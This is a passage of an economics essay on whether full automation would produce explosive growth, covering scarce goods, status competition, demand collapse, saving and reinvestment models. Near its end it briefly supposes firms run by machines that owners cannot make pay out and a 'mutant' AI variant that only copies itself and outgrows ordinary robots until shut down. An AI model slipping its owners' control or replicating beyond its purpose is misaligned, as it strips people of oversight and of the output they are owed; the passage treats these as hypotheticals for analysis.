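Suppose people initially split their spending equally between beaches and ordinary goods, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. The output of ordinary goods then rises 100-fold, which takes about 18 years at 30% annual growth, while the supply of beaches stays the same. At this elasticity, the price of beaches relative to ordinary goods rises by the square of 100, or 10,000-fold. People now spend one cent on ordinary goods for every dollar they spend on beaches, so ordinary goods' share of spending has dropped from 1/2 to 1/101. Another year of 30% growth in ordinary goods adds only 0.3% to GDP. Over the whole period, real GDP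 has slightly less than doubled.

Competition for beaches doesn't make people build more robots, even though the best beaches go to whoever can pay most, because the rent rises too quickly. Measured in machine-made goods, the rent of a beach is the value of a little more beach divided by the value of one more machine-made good. The value of a little more beach stays constant because the average household always has the same amount of beach. The value of one more machine-made good falls at a rate equal to the return minus impatience, or 48% a year, so the rent rises by 48% a year.

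A household could put off its beach holiday and invest the money in robots. It would earn 50%, but the rent would rise by 48% in the meantime. The remaining 2% only just makes up for the household's impatience, so it has no reason to save more to outbid the others. If its utility from machine-made goods is exponential, it still increases its consumption of those goods by only 0.24 units a year. The rent goes to the beach's owner and uses up no robots. Rivalry over goods in fixed supply therefore raises their prices without increasing output.

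Even the rise in prices depends on what happens to demand for other goods. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models people who divide a fixed stock of resources between making an automated good and using the resources directly, and who also bid for a good in fixed supply. If they care equally about the fixed good and the resources they use directly, the total rent on the fixed good equals the resources not used to make the automated good. With 100 units of resources, rent is 40 if the automated good takes 60 and rises to 80 if it takes 20.

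As the automated good gets cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that they spend more on it in total, and rent then falls. Song shows that when people are alike, whether rent rises or falls depends on the curvature of utility from the automated good. In a simulation, better automation raises the price of the fixed good at a curvature of 1.8, leaves it unchanged at 1 and lowers it at 0.6. Beach prices are therefore likely to rise if people become satiated with machine-made goods, but not just because those goods are cheap.

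People who own the fixed goods have an advantage in competing for them. With the same equal weights, and once people have bought the automated goods they want, each person's share of the fixed good is the average of the share they own and their share of other purchasing power. Someone with 1% of that purchasing power and no land gets 0.5% of the beaches, while someone who also owns 3% of the land gets 2%. Automated goods can become plentiful for everyone while access to beaches stays very unequal.

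### Paying for what others cannot have

Sellers can also keep a good scarce when machines could easily make more of it. Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, argue that people value a good more if others want it and cannot have it. They tested this in four experiments with real money.

In the first, 118 participants came to a laboratory in groups of four, six or eight and earned $15 each, which they could spend on a T-shirt designed for the experiment. There were enough shirts for everyone. Each participant wrote down the most they would pay, and anyone whose figure was above a randomly drawn price bought the shirt at that price, so nobody could gain by misstating its value to them. In some groups, the experimenter first rolled a die to choose one, two or three people who could not buy. The others in those groups were willing to pay a median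 of $5, compared with $2.50 in groups where nobody was excluded.

That result might only mean that people took exclusion as a sign that the shirt was scarce or desirable. The second experiment, with 274 participants, therefore auctioned a single shirt in each group to keep supply the same. The highest bidder won and paid their own bid. Standard theory predicts that a seller earns less with fewer bidders. The table shows the expected revenue that Imas and Madarász calculated by simulating auctions from the observed bids.

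| Group size | Everyone can bid | Some people excluded at random |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $1.70 | $4.04 |
| 6 | $3.03 | $4.14 |
| 8 | $3.84 | $4.68 |

When the experimenters instead excluded the people who had said they wanted the shirt least, and announced this, revenue stayed close to the figure in the first column. The winner then had no reason to think that an excluded person had wanted the shirt more. Frank's model cannot explain the difference in revenue, because every auction ended with one person owning a shirt and the rest going without.

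The other two experiments took place online and anonymously, so nobody had to exclude anyone face to face. Both used a print of a painting by one of the researchers. In the third experiment, 446 participants said what they would pay for the print if one, two or three other people each faced a coin toss that could bar that person from buying it. Participants who knew that the others wanted the print at least as much as they did offered an average of $3.67 when one person faced a coin toss and 68 cents more when three did. Those who knew that the others wanted it no more than they did offered about the same amount however many people faced a coin toss.

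In the fourth experiment, 100 people said what they would pay for the print if everyone could buy it, and what they would pay if only 60 of them, chosen at random, could. The median rose from $4 to $6. Imas's later essay says that the median nearly doubled, but that is true only of the 53% who offered more when some people could not buy the print, whose median rose from $5 to $9. Another 22% offered less. A seller whose prints cost at least $2 each to make would earn more by turning away 40 of the 100 customers.

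These results weaken the link between rivalry and production. A robot factory could print a copy for everyone at almost no cost, but the seller may make more money by printing fewer. Some luxury brands already destroy undamaged stock to stay exclusive, and the clothing company Supreme sells fairly standard clothes in small batches at a large markup. If people spend a growing share of their money on limited editions whose numbers do not rise, measured growth slows, as it does with beaches.

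The experiments do not show whether this would happen in a much richer economy. The participants bid small sums for a T-shirt or a print, and nobody tested whether people care more about exclusivity as they become richer. Imas assumes that they do, because people who have met their basic needs can spend more on status. That is plausible, but to establish it, an experiment would have to compare people with very different incomes.

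### Human time as a status good

In one thought experiment about the limit of automation, every household eventually has a machine that can make any good for free. Trainers that sell for €870 today because of their logo would no longer impress anyone, since everybody could have a pair. People who still wanted to stand out would look for something the machine could not multiply, such as other people's time, and would pay for handmade furniture or personal service. Machine-made goods would be useless as payment, so people would have to offer their own working time in return, and jobs, wages and money would survive.

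This is a stronger argument for the survival of work than for continued growth. As with beaches, competition for human time mostly raises its price. People could also display status through land or old paintings, which would still be scarce, without employing anyone.

Human time can confer status only if other people can tell that someone has paid for it. Shirtmakers already embroider initials on factory-made shirts to make them look handmade. Robots could imitate handmade goods much better, including their small flaws, and buyers might need certificates to tell the difference. Services performed in public, such as waiting tables, would be harder to fake as long as robots did not look human.

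### What could change which goods confer status

People compete over several kinds of goods at once. Suppose households already have all the machine-made goods they want for their own sake, but still compete over them and over beaches. If both matter equally to their standing, and satisfaction from each is logarithmic, households always spend half their money on each. Production of machine-made goods grows by 48% a year and GDP by 24%. If machine-made goods account for only a tenth of their standing, production of those goods still grows by 48% a year, but GDP grows by 4.8%.

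Firms can change these proportions by inventing new status markers. Cooper and García-Peñalosa point out that work clothes, sports shoes and two-way radios have become designer jeans, expensive trainers and mobile phones, so Hirsch's list of things that confer status can change. But a new marker adds much to production only if people need more and more of it to stay ahead. A fashion for private spacecraft would require many more robots than a fashion for a logo, which would require almost none.

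In Cooper and García-Peñalosa's model, people also spend more on status goods when they compare themselves with more people. After ten innovations that each raise prestige by 1%, people in circles of ten spend 53% of their money on status goods, compared with 95% for people in circles of 100. Social media may have enlarged these circles by showing people how thousands of strangers live, though users may care less about strangers than about colleagues.

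Cheap copies could lead people to compete more for goods in fixed supply. If people buy diamonds only to look rich, a convincing fake works just as well, and once everyone can make one, neither real nor fake diamonds are much evidence of wealth. Imas and Madarász think that owners of real diamonds also enjoy having something that others want and lack, which a fake cannot provide. The art market fits this view. In *Artificial Authenticity*, Adler (2023) asks why buyers pay vast sums for originals, including digital ones, when anyone can download or 3D-print an identical copy. If buyers want provenance, they will keep bidding for the same few originals however good the copies become.

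Taxes on display can work if governments know which goods people use to show status. Cooper and García-Peñalosa would ban goods that only confer status, but they recognise that most status goods are also useful, and they prefer a selective tax on those. Such a tax may just shift the competition to other goods. A tax on large houses may lead people to compete over old paintings instead, which would slow production, while a tax on paintings may lead them to build larger houses.

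A constant tax on all consumption would not slow the race over machine-made goods, because it raises this year's prices and next year's by the same proportion. A tax on robot income would slow it by lowering the return on saving. In the example with a 50% return, taxing half of that income cuts consumption growth from 48% to 23% a year, and stopping growth takes a tax of 96%. Once everyone is close to the ceiling on satisfaction, nobody would miss the lost output. A tax on beach rents would take money from the owners without changing the number of beaches. Song considers giving everyone an equal budget of points usable only for the fixed good. This would make access more equal, but people who cared little for beaches could no longer exchange their share for something else.

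Keynes hoped for a change in attitudes instead. He expected some people to go on chasing wealth, but thought the rest would no longer feel obliged to applaud them. The continuing market for designer handbags suggests that little of this has happened so far. If robots can make status goods, people would also have to lose almost all interest in rivalry to prevent the explosion. In the example, permanently halving β would delay it by only about a year and a half.

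## Who buys the output when consumers have enough

The last premise of the satiation argument is that nobody else buys the output that satisfied households don't want. Imas assumes this in the example of an island of fish and coconuts, where output collapses.

### Hungry workers and satisfied owners

After full automation, the island consumes only 200 of the 10,000 fish and coconuts that its machines could produce each day. If the workers had money and the same appetites as the owners, the island would consume 2,200. Lack of income accounts for the gap between 200 and 2,200, and satiation accounts for the gap between 2,200 and 10,000. Sharing out the income would produce a one-time, elevenfold increase in output.

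Imas first came across the worry about lost income in a book by Jaron Lanier. Martin Ford similarly argued that an economy built on mass markets must decline under full automation, because the people who buy its products would lose their wages.

Imas turns the parable into a short-run model in which firms produce only what customers order. Households spend a baseline amount B, which rises towards a ceiling as prices fall, plus part of their income. Output is then

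Y = B/(1 − m)

where m is the fraction of each extra dollar of national income that people spend. At first, labour receives 60% of income. Workers spend 90% of any extra income and owners spend 20%, so m is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. With a baseline of 38, output is 38/0.38 = 100.

AI then cuts labour's share to 5% and lowers prices by 30%. Most income goes to owners, so m falls to 0.235. People are nearly satiated, so the baseline rises only to 40. Output falls to 40/0.765, or about 52, although the economy could produce much more than before.

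The collapse happens only if labour's share falls and owners spend a smaller fraction of their extra income than workers do. If labour had kept its 60%, output would have risen to 105. If owners spent the same fraction as workers, it would not matter which group received the income. The table shows how far labour's share can fall before output drops below 100, depending on how strongly baseline spending responds to lower prices.

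| Baseline spending after AI | Labour share needed to keep output at 100 |
|---|---|
| 40 | 57% |
| 50 | 43% |
| 60 | 29% |
| 70 | 14% |
| 80 | 0% |

Imas doubts that growth would turn negative, partly because he thinks labour's share would have to fall a long way. That is true in the lower rows of the table, but in his own example a drop of three percentage points is enough.

Workers could also receive their income as dividends. If they owned shares that paid them 52% of national income on top of their 5% in wages, output would stay at 100. Imas favours a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund that would pay citizens dividends on stakes that nobody can sell. A government could instead tax the owners and buy goods itself, but it would have to buy about 46% of output.

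Satiated owners should not much mind sharing. On the island, an owner would not notice the loss of a fish that the machines can replace for nothing. If owners refuse to share, they must want something besides fish, such as wealth or power, and pursuing it might keep the machines busy.

Firms have little reason to prevent the collapse, because each bears only a small part of the demand it destroys. In a market of ten equal firms, for example, a firm that replaces a worker loses only a tenth of the spending that disappears. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) calculates how much of their savings on wages owners would have to spend to replace the lost demand. Suppose a worker earns $50,000, spends 90% of it and finds no other job, while the machine that replaces them costs $2,000 a year. The owner saves $48,000 and would have to spend $45,000 of it, or 94%. An owner who spends 20% replaces less than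 a quarter of the lost demand.

### Income that nobody spends

Imas's short-run model leaves out investment. An owner who does not spend their income can lend it to someone who builds a factory, and the builder's orders then replace the missing consumption. The same reply applies to "ghost GDP", a popular version of the collapse argument from the research firm Citrini. Fortune (2026) objects that the ghost GDP argument assumes displaced wages vanish from the economy. Money that a firm saves on wages normally becomes profit for its owners or lower prices for its customers.

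For investment to fill the gap, interest rates have to fall until firms want to borrow everything that households want to save. Central banks cannot push rates far below zero, because savers would hold cash instead. If firms do not want to borrow enough at the lowest possible rate, output and incomes fall until households save only as much as firms borrow.

In Imas's second example, investment starts at 15% of output. After AI cuts labour's share, investment would have to exceed 50% of output to keep output at 100. Otherwise output falls to about 37. We can reproduce these figures with a fixed baseline of 23 and investment that stays at 15% of output, since 23/(1 − 0.235 − 0.15) is about 37. The fall is larger than in the first example because investment shrinks along with sales.

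Whether interest rates would reach their floor depends on what an extra machine can earn. On the island, nets catch only fish and harvesters pick only coconuts, so another machine earns nothing. In the robot economy with a 50% return, a firm could profit by borrowing at any rate below 50% to buy robots. Investing half of output would be extraordinary today, but a household with a curvature of 2 would choose to invest 48% at that return. The demand collapse therefore happens only if machines can replace workers but there is nothing worthwhile for them to build.

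The danger is greater before full automation, when returns are lower. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, work through a case in which automation raises capital's share of income from 40% to 43%. If the central bank keeps everyone employed, output eventually rises by 10%. If it leaves the real interest rate unchanged, output falls by 7%, because income shifts from workers, who spend all of it, to owners of capital, who save some. Firms then expect weak sales and invest less than they would at full employment.

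Fornaro and Wolf stress that they are not predicting a slump. In their example, lower interest rates can turn the slump into a boom, but safe bonds pay only 0.5% at the start, so the central bank has little room to cut. They suggest paying part of firms' wage bills, which would raise workers' incomes and hold down inflation. Under full automation there would be no wages to subsidise, so governments would have to support incomes in another way, such as Imas's dividends.

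Imas has further reasons to think output is unlikely to shrink. He expects automation to be gradual, with people keeping an advantage in work that needs physical presence or trust. Rich owners could spend more on new products such as life extension, and firms could invest in developing products they expect to sell to them. He also expects political pressure to lead to more social insurance or shorter working weeks before output falls. He still thinks weak demand could push growth towards the lower end of current forecasts.

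### Monopoly prices

Output can also stop growing while people still want more, if sellers gain by keeping goods scarce. Saint-Paul (2001), in *Distribution and Growth in an Economy with Limited Needs*, assumes that people can have enough of any one good and that a monopolist sells each good. As people get closer to having enough, a price cut brings fewer extra sales, so the monopolist charges a higher multiple of its costs.

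Suppose people would take ten units of a good if it were free, and the price they will pay falls in a straight line as they get more. The price elasticity at c units is then (10 − c)/c. The table also assumes that the number of workers making the good stays fixed and that one worker makes as much as one person consumes.

| Units per person | Price elasticity | Price as a multiple of cost | Real wage, in units of the good |
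|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 4.5 | 1.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.0 | No limit | 0 |

In Saint-Paul's model, wages rise with productivity until people consume about three units each, then fall. He calls these ranges the "Solovian" and "Marxian" zones, after the economists Robert Solow and Karl Marx. The Marxian zone exists only if workers cannot easily move into designing new goods. If unions set wages, pay keeps up with productivity, but technical progress reduces employment in the industries that make goods.

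The monopolist stops expanding at five units even if production costs nothing, because selling more would lower its revenue, although people would take ten. Robots could make this outcome common if patents protected the goods they make. But if any firm with robots could copy a product, competition would drive its price down towards cost.

Markets may also fail to invent the goods that would keep people from becoming satiated. Using a later model, *Secular Satiation* (Saint-Paul, 2017) finds that a planner who cared about consumers would never let them stay satiated. Someone who has all ten units they want of the only good on sale loses almost nothing by giving up a tenth of a unit. If the same resources make a tenth of a unit of an equally useful new good, the gain is about 200 times the loss. But inventors in the model respond to market prices, which depend on the cost of making goods and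 not on whether people have enough of them.

Whether consumers become satiated can depend on how many new goods they expect. If they expect many, they save more to buy them later. This lowers interest rates, which makes research cheaper to finance, so the goods are more likely to arrive. If they expect few, the same economy can end up satiated.

### Too little saving

In Imas's model, people save more than firms want to invest. *Robots Are Us*, by Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, describes the opposite problem, in which output falls because people save too little and the capital stock shrinks.

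Their model has two goods, called corn and prayers. Capital and computer code produce corn, while people produce prayers. People work when young, either writing code or praying, and spend their savings when old. When code starts to last longer, wages rise at first because programmers' work has become more valuable. Later, programmers compete with all the code already in use, which Kotlikoff describes in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?* as competing with "dead coders". Their wages fall, many go back to praying, and wages fall there too.

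The young then have less to save, while the old sell their capital to pay for consumption. In a simulation that Imas reports, the young save 20% of their income, and the share of code that survives from one period to the next rises from zero to 70%. National income rises by 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below its starting point. Capital falls by 65%, wages by 25% and long-run welfare by 16.5%. When the young save 85% of their income instead, welfare rises permanently.

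Nobody in this model has enough corn, so it is not a case of satiation. Imas points out that the remedies also differ, since his model supports giving income to people who will spend it, while this one supports giving it to people who will save it. Broad ownership of capital could direct some income to both groups.

*Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015) finds that in some versions of its model, small advances in robot productivity make later generations worse off, while large ones make them better off. Full automation would be a very large advance, so falling wages may be a weaker reason to expect capital to shrink in the long run than during the transition.

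Automation no longer needs workers' savings once the owners of machines save enough to pay for it themselves. Edhan and Hellman (2026) call this point "breakaway" in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*. Suppose output is 100 and continued automation requires investment of 25. Workers earn 60 and save a tenth of it, which gives 6. Machine owners earn 40 and save half, which gives 20, so automation still depends on workers' savings. If output then falls to 90 but owners receive 70% of it, they save 31.5 and can cover the whole investment. More automation can make further automation easier to finance even while it lowers output.

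### Owners, governments and machines

Machine owners who already have enough to consume may keep saving because they like being rich. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, capitalists get satisfaction from wealth itself. They value consumption next year at only 57% of consumption now, so if they cared only about consumption, they would need a 75% return to keep their consumption from falling over time. Because they also value wealth, they hold on to it at a return of 5.5%.

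Their appetite for wealth is also hard to satisfy. Doubling a capitalist's wealth lowers the value they place on a little more wealth by only 12%, compared with 75% if the curvature were 2, and total satisfaction from wealth has no ceiling. Fornaro and Wolf cite research by Atif Mian, Ludwig Straub and Amir Sufi, which finds that such preferences describe the saving of the richest 1% of Americans well. This is reasonable evidence that rich people don't save only to consume. It is weaker evidence about an economy in which everybody has plenty, since wealth might then confer less security or power.

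A love of wealth increases production only if people hold their wealth as machines. If they hold land or old paintings, their demand raises prices but not production. An owner with a large enough project is a more reliable source of demand. Someone who wants to settle other planets, for instance, could use a thousand times today's industrial output and still want more.

Governments can buy robots whether or not their citizens want anything more. Suppose two rival states start with equal numbers of robots. One consumes all its output, and the other reinvests enough to expand its stock by 30% a year. After ten years the second has nearly 14 times as many robots as the first, and it could use them to make weapons. The first state would therefore have good reason to invest too. Erdil and Besiroglu note that military strength, energy use and computer chip production could grow explosively even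 if something held back GDP.

This race depends on relative strength, so it can continue however much both sides already have. But it speeds up growth only if the states compete in productive capacity. If both spent a fixed share of output on weapons, they would have more weapons as output grew but no extra robots to make output grow faster. An agreement to limit robot factories could end the race if each side could check that the other was complying.

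Machines might become buyers. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus*, describes a "well-functioning economy where machines produce solely for machines" and calls it a fallacy that demand has to come from humans. A machine needs energy, repairs and spare parts, much as a worker needs food. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if machines can own property, their preferences also influence prices and count towards world output, and machines may not care for services provided by humans.

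Some experimental evidence suggests that AI agents can trade without being instructed to. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) gave agents limited resources and made them need energy to keep operating. The agents produced things, exchanged resources and negotiated over opportunities. But because the researchers had built in the need for energy, the experiments show only that machines can act as customers when they have needs. They don't show whether people would give machines needs that grow without limit, or let them own anything.

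### Firms that sell only to one another

Sharma (2026) describes an economy with no final customers, in which firms trade only with each other and reinvest everything they earn. John von Neumann published a growth model of this kind in 1937. In his model, every good is used to make other goods, and the economy grows fastest when all its goods expand in the right proportions.

Suppose one firm makes chips and another makes robots, and each uses up its inputs within a year. The chip firm turns 100 robots into 260 chips, and the robot firm turns 200 chips into 130 robots. If one robot trades for two chips, the chip firm gives up 200 chips for its robots and ends with 260, and the robot firm gives up 100 robots for its chips and ends with 130. Both firms earn a 30% return and can repeat the exchange on a scale 30% larger, without ever needing to sell to households.

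National accounts would record this as economic growth. GDP excludes goods that firms use up in production during the year but includes additions to the stock of equipment and materials, which count as investment, a part of final demand. At two chips per robot, the firms use up goods worth 200 robots and produce goods worth 260, so GDP is worth 60 robots in the first year and 78 in the second. It grows by 30% a year while consumption stays at zero.

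Other ways of valuing output would give a different answer. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (2026) defines the purpose of an economy as the consumption it provides, valued at the prices human consumers would pay. A good used only in production, such as an engine never sold to households, has no such price. Trammell's version of GDP would also give little weight to robots whose output nobody wanted, because it counts what people would have consumed if they had saved nothing.

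Firms can also buy large amounts of equipment without expanding. In one simulation in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), machines wear out faster as automation increases. Raising automation from zero to 0.25 on the model's scale increases spending on replacements from 11% to 22% of output, while output falls by 12% and consumption by 26%. Gross domestic product includes these replacements, so a better measure of whether the number of robots is growing would subtract them.

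It is harder to explain why anyone would want an economy of chips and robots. An investor who cares only about consumption buys shares for the dividends, but a firm that reinvests everything forever never pays any. The investor could sell the shares, but the buyer would face the same problem. Owners would want such an economy only if they expected to consume later or valued the machines, the wealth or the power for their own sake. It could also continue without anyone wanting it, if managers or machines controlled the firms and owners could not make them pay out.

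### How a few reinvestors could come to own most of the economy

Growth can continue even if only a small group wants endless expansion, because that group could end up with most of the wealth by reinvesting. Suppose reinvestors own 1% of all wealth, earn 30% a year and put all of it into more machines. Everyone else consumes their whole return, so their wealth stays the same. The reinvestors overtake everyone else once their wealth has grown 99-fold, which takes about 18 years.

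| Years | Reinvestors' wealth | Everyone else's wealth | Reinvestors' share | Growth of total wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 1% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 14 | 99 | 12% | 3.7% |
| 18 | 112 | 99 | 53% | 16% |
| 25 | 706 | 99 | 88% | 26% |
| 30 | 2,620 | 99 | 96% | 29% |

For the first ten years, this looks like an economy with ordinary growth and mostly satisfied people. The group's initial size matters little. If reinvestors started with only a millionth of all wealth, they would overtake everyone else in 53 years. If other people's wealth also grew, by 10% a year, reinvestors who started with 1% would need about 28 years.

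This kind of accumulation is easier with machines than with human skill. Mookherjee and Ray stress in *Growth, Automation and the Long Run Share of Labor* that a person can multiply their claims on physical capital, such as robots, indefinitely but cannot do the same with their own abilities.

Competition could select among firms in a similar way. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) assumes that firms tend to maximise their growth within environmental limits. Under that assumption, a firm that pays out half its profits expands more slowly than a rival that reinvests them all, so payments to human owners are hard to sustain. But today's shareholders can often insist on dividends, and a firm that ignores them may find it hard to raise money.

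The argument also assumes that the people who reinvest will keep doing so. In Saint-Paul's *Secular Satiation*, people differ in patience, and the patient end up with almost all the wealth. But they save in order to consume later, so they eventually have enough of everything. Selection for patience can therefore produce an economy owned mostly by satiated people, and growth explodes only if some owners want expansion for its own sake.

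Reinvestors' wealth can keep growing across generations even if most of it goes to heirs who don't reinvest. Suppose the wealth grows 30% a year, and every 30 years the reinvestors die and leave 99% of it to such heirs. The 1% left to people who do reinvest would still be worth about 26 times what the previous generation of reinvestors started with. A company or foundation could avoid this loss because it has no heirs.

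Taxes would slow the process. Taxing half the return reduces the reinvestors' growth to 15% a year, so they take about 33 years to overtake everyone else. To stop their wealth growing, a government would have to tax away the whole return. If it gives the revenue to people who want more goods, consumption rises and fewer robots get built. If it buys its own robots instead, production can grow as fast as before.

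A tax in one country may miss much of the return. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models Britain with a foreign owner of AI. The British government can tax the robots and servers in Britain, but the AI model and its intellectual property stay abroad. If machine owners could move to a country that didn't tax their profits, selection would favour that country, which could come to hold most of the world's machines.

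Ownership rules could work better than taxes if they cover most machines. If every citizen held an equal stake in the machines and could not sell it, as Imas proposes for his fund, citizens who had enough could vote to stop expanding. The few who wanted more could invest only their own dividends. But if they could use those dividends to buy private robots, expansion would begin again outside the fund.

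Falling returns would end explosive growth, but wealth would still shift to people who reinvest their returns. Suppose the return halves each time total wealth doubles, because good sites and cheap energy run out. Reinvestors who start with 1% of total wealth still overtake everyone else in about 20 years. By then total wealth is growing by less than 8% a year, and growth falls below 3% by the time wealth reaches ten times its original level.

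Selection could also act on the machines. *An Economy of AI Agents* discusses a 2023 model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which AI can make either goods for people or copies of itself, and "mutant" machines can appear. Suppose ordinary robots spend half their output on goods for people and multiply by 15% a year, while a variant makes only copies and multiplies by 30%. If the variant starts as 1% of all robots, it outnumbers the ordinary ones after about 37 years. Owners who noticed in time could shut the variant down, and would have a strong reason to, since it would give them nothing to consume.
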